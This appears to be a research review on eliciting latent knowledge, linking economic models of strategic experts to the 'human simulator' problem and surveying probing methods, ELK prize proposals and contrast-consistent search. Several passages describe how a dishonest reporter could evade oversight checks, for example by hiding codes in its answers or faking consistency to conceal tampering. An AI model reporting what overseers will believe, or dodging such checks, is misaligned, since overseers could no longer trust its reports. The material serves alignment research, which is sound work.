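They also prove a more general result. If the expert's signal can take any value on a continuous scale and contains information about her ability, full honesty is impossible for almost any combination of prior beliefs and preferences over reputation. Some signals make an expert look more able, so she wants to claim one of those. In their main examples, the expert moves her report towards what the evaluator expected, because an extreme prediction suggests bad information.

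Suppose everyone expects a company to earn 100 and the expert's signal is 120. If the signal and the earlier expectation deserve equal weight, her best estimate is 110. In a version of the model where these beliefs follow a bell curve, she would do best to claim that her signal was 110. An evaluator who understands this can't take such claims literally. There is still an equilibrium in which the expert says only whether her signal was above or below 100. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) describes this as communicating the direction of the information but not its intensity.

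Honesty is still an equilibrium if no outcome is more likely than another beforehand, or if the expert's signal is either exactly right or completely uninformative. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful, but the theory did not predict all the results.

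The dishonest expert in the growth example agrees with the evaluator about which outcome is more likely and conceals only that she is less sure. If her signal were correct 95 per cent of the time, the same inequality would allow honesty for any q between 0.05 and 0.95. The human simulator, by contrast, is most worrying when the predictor has overwhelming evidence that people are wrong. In the two-outcome model, an expert with such evidence would disclose it, provided she expected the evaluator to learn the outcome.

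### Passing a test without knowing anything

The expert in these models has some information. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra asked in 1998 whether somebody with none could pass a test designed to identify real forecasters. They considered calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she announces a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she announces. They proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather, by choosing her forecasts partly at random.

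Without the randomness, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance. She could then prevent any forecaster from being calibrated by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and keeping it dry otherwise.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to any test that uses a limited amount of data and rarely fails a real expert. Suppose that a candidate states probabilities for what will happen, and the tester then accepts or rejects her on the basis of those probabilities and the actual events. The theorem has the following form:

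- Condition: whatever the true probabilities are, a candidate who states them passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Conclusion: a candidate who knows nothing can choose her statements at random in such a way that, whatever happens, she passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

A tester could ask a candidate for the probability that a storm will hit each of ten regions, and reject her if it hits the region she called least likely. The least likely of ten regions can't have a probability above 10 per cent, so a real expert passes at least 90 per cent of the time. But someone who picks a region at random and calls it the least likely also passes 90 per cent of the time, wherever the storm goes.

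The general proof treats the test as a game between the ignorant candidate and an opponent who chooses what happens. If the opponent chose at random using known probabilities, the candidate could state those probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the candidate has a single random strategy that passes with at least that probability whatever the opponent chooses.

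In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni studied tests with unlimited data. They called a test future-independent if the decision to reject a candidate at a given time depends only on the events and forecasts up to that time. An ignorant candidate can pass any such test that is unlikely to reject a real expert. Some other tests do reject her, but they use her predictions about what would follow events that have not yet happened when the tester rejects her. These tests require a complete theory, covering every possible history, at the start, so a tester can't use them on someone who announces only the chance of rain tomorrow.

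A tester can also avoid the theorem's result if she already knows something about how the events arise. Suppose she knows that a coin has a fixed bias and asks candidates to state it before 10,000 tosses. She accepts anyone whose number is within two percentage points of the proportion of heads. A person who knows the bias will almost always pass, but no method of guessing works for every possible bias. The theorem doesn't cover this test because it applies only to tests that a real expert would pass whatever the probabilities are, including when the chance of heads changes from toss to toss.

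These theorems are a reason not to treat a passed test as proof of knowledge, but they don't explain the human simulator. The ignorant candidate can pass by exploiting the rules of the test, without knowing what the tester believes about the weather, whereas the human simulator has learned a great deal about the labeller. Ordinary tests in machine learning also resemble the coin more than the storm, because researchers usually assume that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. A reporter that had learned nothing would fail such a test, but a human simulator would pass because it had learned to predict the labels.

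### Paying forecasters to predict another panel

In 1936, John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A sensible competitor therefore chooses the faces she expects others to choose rather than the ones she likes best, and she knows that they are making the same calculation. Keynes thought professional investors behaved similarly when they tried to guess what other investors would think.

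Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, deliberately use this kind of competition for questions that nobody will be able to settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. They recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two independent groups, and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median forecast. They hope each forecaster will work carefully because she expects the others to do so.

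In their simplest example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A guess of 0 takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. They win a prize if all three give the same number, so there is an equilibrium at each of these numbers. But suppose one of them, Anna, always does the serious modelling, and the other two know that somebody in the group does. If the prize is worth the effort, the only equilibrium left is for all three to answer 500 million.

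Karger and colleagues also give a model in which a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize. Write θ for the true answer, f for her forecast and m for the average forecast of the others. Once she has done her research, she wants to minimise:

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²

Here α measures how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects θ and m to be:

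f = (α × expected θ + π × expected m) / (α + π)

In their model, every forecaster receives independent and unbiased information, so her best estimate of θ is also her best estimate of m, and she reports it. A larger prize then encourages more research without distorting her report.

The result changes if she expects the others to share a bias. Suppose the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, and she thinks the other panel will underestimate deaths by 100,000. By the formula, she should report 90,000 fewer deaths than she expects. Karger and colleagues answer that people with strong records are unlikely to share such a bias. Top forecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of questions that did have answers.

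Karger and colleagues instead address the problem of private information by suggesting large teams whose members share what they find. Otherwise, a forecaster who reads a relevant article in a language that few people know might ignore it because the other team won't have seen it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. But if each person's chance is only 0.1 per cent, the whole team misses it about 95 per cent of the time. A team of any size will miss tampering that nobody can detect.

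Karger and colleagues' main experiment used ten questions that did have answers, about subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. In early June 2021, participants forecast the figures for 30 June. For each question, they gave a middle estimate and four other numbers describing their uncertainty. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. They also recruited 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in an earlier tournament, whose forecasts served as the target for the reciprocal group.

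| Group | Participants | Median error, middle estimates | Median error, all five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters, with prizes for accuracy | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are scaled so that the lottery group's mean is 0 and lower is better. On middle estimates, the difference between the accuracy and reciprocal groups was small enough to be due to chance. On all five numbers, the accuracy group did slightly but significantly better. Both groups beat the lottery group on both measures.

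The experiment shows that rewarding people for predicting a good panel's forecasts can motivate them about as well as rewarding them for predicting the truth. But the participants had no private information that the superforecasters lacked, and the superforecasters' prizes depended on the actual outcomes. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the panel is wrong and a participant can tell.

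Karger and colleagues then asked two teams, each with a dozen strong forecasters, to predict US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The teams also predicted how many people would die if the government immediately adopted any one of eleven policies or either of two combinations of policies. Their forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues believe that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the forecasters were trying to match one another. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the same method for long-range risks, where shared blind spots would be even harder to discover.

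### Where the likeness ends

All these informants can succeed without giving the evaluator the information she wants, but they differ in what they know and in whether later evidence would help.

| Informant | Does the informant know better than the evaluator? | Does the informant predict the evaluator's belief? | Would later evidence solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes man | Yes | Yes, from hints | Yes, if the boss pays for accuracy |
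| Slanted newspaper | Often | Yes, from what readers already think | Yes, if readers learn the truth often enough |
| Expert with a reputation | Yes, through a private signal | Yes, including how the evaluator will judge her | Not by itself, since the evaluator already sees the outcome |
| Ignorant test-taker | No | No, she only needs to know the test | No, since the test already uses the outcomes |
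| Forecaster under reciprocal scoring | Sometimes | Yes, the other panel's forecasts | Yes, but the method is meant for questions without it |
| Human simulator | The predictor does | Yes | Only if it covers the hard cases |

Economists described this behaviour before Christiano and colleagues did. The closest match is the yes man, a subordinate who has better information than her boss but works out what the boss believes and reports something close to that, because nobody will discover the true answer.

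But the yes man has a stronger reason to be dishonest than the human simulator does. In the example, her expected penalty is about 41 higher if she reports honestly. When the training labels are correct, the human simulator scores no better than the direct translator, and Prendergast's model doesn't predict which of two equally good functions training will produce. The model fits ELK more closely when some labels are wrong in predictable ways.

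The boss and the worker also both understand what it means for a project to take 20 weeks, and Prendergast's problem is only to get the worker to say the number. With an ontology mismatch, even a willing reporter would need a translation that nobody knows how to check.

The yes man still has her own estimate when she gives a false report. If the boss started paying for accuracy, she could report 21.6 weeks the next day. A human simulator that answers from the footage alone has no honest answer it could give instead, so the designer would still have to find the information about the diamond in the predictor's activations.

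## Does a probe read out an answer or work it out for itself?

A reporter can report hidden tampering honestly only if it uses what the predictor has already computed. Researchers who train probes have argued for years about how to tell whether a probe does this or solves the task itself.

The simplest common probe is linear. Alain and Bengio write it as:

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. The softmax function turns these totals into probabilities by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the totals for "yes" and "no" are 2 and 0, the probe gives "yes" a probability of about 0.88.

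To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs and saves the activations. She then adjusts W and b to raise the probe's average logarithmic score on the labels. Any local maximum of this score is also a global maximum, so training can't get stuck at an inferior solution. Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict the label in cases like the test cases. It doesn't show that the network learned the property in training, or that the network uses it. Alain and Bengio put probes in a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent after the input passed through the random layers.

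### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe reveals something about the network or has "just learned the task." If the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model that produces a list of activations for each word in a sentence. They trained probes to sort words into 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For a control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. Because the tags were random, ELMo could not have learned them, and a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity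 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may give higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

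Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe, because the activations may also carry information that helps with those tags.

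### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a probe, a label to which it gave probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send. A label with probability 0.5 would take 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 would take about 0.15. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it. The total number of bits is the description length.

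One way to calculate it is to let Alice send the labels in batches. She sends the first batch without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that batch, use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(batch 2) + log₂ p₂(batch 3) + …]

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i batches gives to the whole of the next batch. If the activations represent a property in a simple way, the probe learns it from a few examples and the message stays short. Another method charges directly for the probe's weights, and gave similar results. Voita and Titov used it to repeat Hewitt and Liang's comparison, with a probe that had two hidden layers:

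| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (each word without its context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

Without any probe, the message would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the message for the random tags is about 1.6 times as long. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter description length for them.

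### Do activations contain more than the input?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between reading out a property and learning the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average logarithmic loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of H(T | R). On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large it is.

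But a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. BERT, the language model that Pimentel and colleagues studied, computes its activations R from a sentence S by a fixed procedure, so by the data processing inequality, R can't contain more information about T than S does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, R also contains no less, because the sentence can be recovered from it. In that case I(T; R) = I(T; S), whatever BERT has learned.

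Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word in the same way in every context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It gave more information about the grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent. The true gains cannot be negative, but some of the estimates were, because real probes and data are limited. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Description length is one candidate.

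The same reasoning applies to the SmartVault. The predictor calculates its activations from the actions and the first part of the video, so they contain no more information about the diamond than those inputs do. With unlimited computing power and a good enough model of the world, a reporter could ignore the predictor and work out the diamond's location from the same inputs. People want the predictor's knowledge because they don't have the resources to repeat the work that produced it.

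### Testing whether the network uses the property

A probe may also find something that the network never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT became worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

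| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT seems to depend on parts of speech, although part of the damage came from removing so many directions (585). When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part of speech back and retrained the next step, accuracy recovered to 92.7 per cent. A probe could also find where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy barely predicted how much BERT relied on the property.

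If removing a property does no harm, that only shows that the network doesn't need it at that point for that task. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. In these tests, the input also included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

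### What has changed by 2025 and 2026

Researchers still routinely use these tests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues cover control tasks, probe complexity and amnesic probing, and advise care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's control task almost unchanged.

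Other researchers have adapted the control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe might only be detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two grammatical properties that depend more on context than on the word itself, because random tags for each word were easier to predict than those properties.

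A simpler check, now common, is to shuffle all the labels and retrain the probe. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this reduced accuracy on a task with three possible answers from 69 to 91 per cent, depending on the model, to about 33 per cent. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. The probes scored between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.49 with shuffled ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

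Shuffling the labels is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. They give each word a random tag that stays the same everywhere, so a powerful probe can learn the tags and apply them to new sentences. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a probe that could learn the real task by itself would score at chance on new cases. Shuffling can therefore catch a faulty experiment, but it can't show whether the probe read out the answer or worked it out for itself.

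*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier given only the text of each scenario, not the activations, and keeps whole types of scenario out of the probe's training. If the text alone gave equally good predictions, the probe's success would be little evidence about the model. In the SmartVault, the equivalent would be a classifier given only the footage. On nights that people can label correctly, it would do as well as an honest reporter, so the comparison couldn't show which kind of reporter the designer had.

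Removal tests have critics too. One example is *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026), where "ablation" means removal. A network may represent a property along several directions, which is why Elazar and colleagues retrained their probe after each removal.

### Penalising the form of the reporter

Christiano and colleagues also tried to get an honest reporter by restricting its form. They add a penalty to the loss that the reporter earns on the labelled cases:

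Total loss = L(r) + λ × penalty(r)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same L(r), so the penalty determines which has the lower total loss. The builder needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

The most obvious choice is a penalty for complexity. As in the Game of Life example, the direct translator needs only a dictionary, while the human simulator needs the whole human model. The dictionary can be even smaller if the designer trains a separate reporter for each kind of question. The breaker replies that the simulator's size depends only on the human model, whereas the translator's size can grow with the predictor. Suppose the human simulator takes 1,000 units to describe, and the direct translator takes 100 if the predictor reasons about solid objects. If each step down to molecules,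 atoms and then fields adds 400 units, the translator takes 500, 900 and then 1,300, so the human simulator is simpler when the predictor reasons about fields.

Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and couldn't continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They still find it plausible that translating the workings of existing deep-learning models would be complex.

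In ordinary probing, a simple probe's success is good evidence that the model already represents the property, because working it out would take a more complicated probe. A weighted sum can't parse a sentence by itself, so if it predicts grammatical relations well, the model must already have done most of the parsing. For a large predictor, reading out the diamond's location may be more complicated than working out what a human would believe, so a strict size limit could exclude the direct translator but still allow the human simulator. Even a linear reporter might only report whether the screen will show a diamond, since the predictor has to compute what the screen will show and a weighted sum of its activations might reveal this. Such a reporter would give the right answer on every correctly labelled night.

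A penalty for computation time is meant to favor the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already inferred, over the human simulator, which has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. The lookup might still be slow in a predictor with 10 trillion nodes, but the translator can reuse the predictor's work, and this advantage may grow with the predictor's size. The breaker therefore has to assume that imitating human reasoning is fairly easy in all the training cases. Adding hard puzzles, such as encrypted messages, might not help, because they could defeat the direct translator as well. The designer would need cases that require a lot of computation from the human simulator but little from the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out such a dataset, and they think this counterexample leaves much more hope than the others they had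 considered.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the predicted footage last. The human simulator needs that footage, while the direct translator can use earlier results about the diamond. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. Once the predictor has inferred the theft, the direct translator can answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, but the human simulator needs the later prediction of whether the rip will show. The penalty also has to count the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all its work.

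In the counterexample, a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the robber will take it. The direct translator therefore takes longer than a reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is.

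Another penalty increases with the logarithm of the number of different predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers. A direct translator might test whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's net are equal, which would be meaningless in a different net. A human simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. It could avoid the penalty by containing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsensical answers for any other. This description is short if the predictor follows a few rules repeated many times, as in the Game of Life. Such a predictor can also have an enormous number of nodes, which the breaker needs to overcome the penalties for complexity and time.

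Finally, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a reporter's answers across similar nights. If the actions on two nights are almost identical but the reporter describes tampering only on the night when people could see it, the designer has reason to be suspicious. Christiano and colleagues argue that a dishonest reporter might also learn to pass these checks, but they say their argument is far from conclusive.

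### The ELK prize

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a competition for better proposals that attracted 197 entries in January and February 2022. The centre awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples that the centre had listed so far. The centre then described new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

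One group of entries that earned honourable mentions proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because the direct translator can tell apart two worlds with the same predicted footage and the human simulator can't.

A dishonest reporter can satisfy this by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think there was a 20 per cent chance of a hidden theft. The reporter could scramble the activations into a number between 1 and 100 and answer "gone" whenever the number is 20 or less. Its answers would vary with the predictor's internal state and fit what a person would believe, but they would have nothing to do with whether the diamond was still there. If the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, so is this randomised version.

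Several prize-winning entries required the answers to be useful to another AI system. For example, a model with limited computing power would try to guess the predictor's activations from the answers, which would be hard if the answers were scrambled. But a reporter can hide a code in its choice of words. If the designer allows only plain answers that are consistent with one another, the reporter can still hide one in its answers about things that the footage leaves open, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The footage also leaves open whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might use its answer to that question for the code instead of answering honestly.

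Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. In a series of thefts, a robber might raise a fake screen in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator describes the last two thefts in nearly the same way, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". Deciding when two worlds are similar is difficult. If the predictor stores information as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning.

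Other entrants suggested starting with a simple predictor, for which honest translation might be the easiest way to answer, and updating the reporter as the predictor grows. The centre compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that systems which learn honesty early will stay honest because they need only small updates. The hope could fail if the predictor starts to model the world in a completely different way. The reporter would then need a new translation for that part of the predictor, and adding a human simulator might be easier.

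### What probing leaves unasked

Researchers who work on probing or ELK need to know whether a trained component uses what the network has computed or computes the answer itself. In probing terms, the human simulator is a probe that has learned its task, which is to label footage as a person would. If a probe learns to identify parts of speech itself, its labels are still correct, and the researcher is wrong only about the network. But a reporter that learns to label footage itself gives wrong answers about the diamond when people can't tell what happened to it.

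Even proof that a reporter reads its answer from the predictor would not show that the answer is true. A probe that detects whether the screen will show a diamond could be linear and selective and have a short description. It could also pass a removal test, because the predictor can't forecast the footage without that information. Only ELK addresses how to choose between a reporter that reads out what will appear to be true and one that reads out what is true, when both fit every label that people can supply.

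## Can probes find the truth where labels are missing or wrong?

True answers must be consistent with each other, so a designer can look for contradictions among a reporter's answers without knowing which are right. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which each of the human simulator's answers looks reasonable on its own, but the pattern of answers across many nights does not.

A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over a certain range of plans, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of faking the footage, so the diamond appears safe about 2 per cent of the time. Some of these plans share a feature, X, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location. The predictor has learned that X helps corrupt the camera, and it assigns a 49 per cent chance to tampering when X is present. People can see X but don't realise it matters,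 so they still put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent.

When X is present, the predictor forecasts footage of a safe diamond about half the time. The human simulator interprets that footage as a person would. Either the vault stopped the robber or it faked the picture, and a person who thinks these equally likely gives each a 50 per cent chance. She almost rules out both happening together, because either one explains the footage. On the other nights the footage shows a theft, so the simulator's average for each explanation across all nights is about 25 per cent.

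| Reporter, when X is present | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give the 0.5 per cent for the human simulator, although their other numbers imply about 0.25 per cent. Both figures are far below 6 per cent, so tampering and safety look strongly anticorrelated in the simulator's answers. They don't in the direct translator's answers, so the designer can penalise any reporter whose answers show this pattern. In a real vault the two events might not be independent, because the system might have the resources for only one of them, but the human simulator's answers would still show the stronger negative correlation.

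This check needs no labels for individual nights. The designer asks the reporter about many nights and compares how often the diamond appears safe when X is present with how often people would expect it to. The human simulator produces a negative correlation if people underestimate this frequency, as they do here, and a positive one if they overestimate it.

Christiano and colleagues compare the approach to a result about interactive proofs, in which a weak questioner checks the claims of much more powerful provers. The questioner can verify far more with two provers who can't communicate than with one, because neither knows what the other has been asked, which makes a false story hard to keep consistent. A reporter that answers about each night separately is in a similar position, so honesty might be the easiest way for it to stay consistent.

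But a dishonest reporter could learn to fake the consistency. It would start from the human simulator's answers, search for properties that those answers would correlate suspiciously, and adjust the answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the footage. This requires information about which way people are wrong about X. Extracting that from the predictor might take more computation than translating honestly, but a model only twice the size of the human model could reveal many of the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, running the intermediate model many times still takes little computation by comparison.

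A reporter that did this could even look more consistent than the direct translator, and Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether that makes the approach unworkable. They suspect that a reporter can always cheat in some way, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that searches for the truth in a real network using only consistency. CCS relies on the claim that few features of a language model other than truth are consistent under negation. For example, if "cats are mammals" is true, "cats are not mammals" must be false.

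CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, which removes most of the obvious difference that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to lower this loss, summed over all the questions:

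L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from always answering 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows tie, although one probe classifies "cats are mammals" as true and the other classifies it as false. CCS only sorts the questions into two groups, and researchers use some correct answers to decide which group to call true.

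Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the problem goes well beyond this choice of sign. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, and write h for its value, 1 or 0. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of:

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

If h is 1 whenever a person would say that the diamond is there, the human simulator's answers have zero loss. So do the direct translator's answers, and those of a probe that only registers whether the question has an even number of letters. The proof shows that such probes could exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be changed to give arbitrary answers without changing a symmetrical version of the loss. Any success CCS has must therefore come from which features are prominent in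 the activations, and the loss gives no reason to expect truth to be the most prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS and two other label-free methods then recovered Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

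That looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. The word "positive" or "negative" appeared in two places, once as Alice's opinion and once as the answer under test.

A further experiment comes closer to ELK, because Alice never stated an opinion about the text in question. The model saw examples in which she classified texts by topic. She was right about every topic except companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign of each probe using only the other topics, where Alice's answers were correct. This design can separate a translator from a simulator of a fictional person. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on the other topics. The rest of the CCS probes stayed accurate,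 as did most probes from the other two methods.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more demanding consistency checks to have the same weakness. A capable language model is likely to represent what other people believe, because that helps it predict what they write, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts. Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar's group replies that a model of internet text probably represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

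*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by grouping similar contrast pairs and rescaling each group separately to remove distracting features. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which tests language models for coherent belief and choice, makes a more limited claim for consistency. Unlike proper scoring rules, its tests don't need true outcomes, but it presents them as a complement to those rules.

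### Learning from easy or unreliable labels

Researchers can also use the labels they have, by training a probe on questions that people can answer and testing it on questions where the model gives wrong answers. For this purpose, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, the model was trained to raise the first digit of the true sum by one, so 27 + 35 came to 72. When asked whether one text implied or contradicted another, it was trained to base its answer on the presence of words such as "not" and "never". Eight language models and 12 sets of questions gave 96 quirky models in all.

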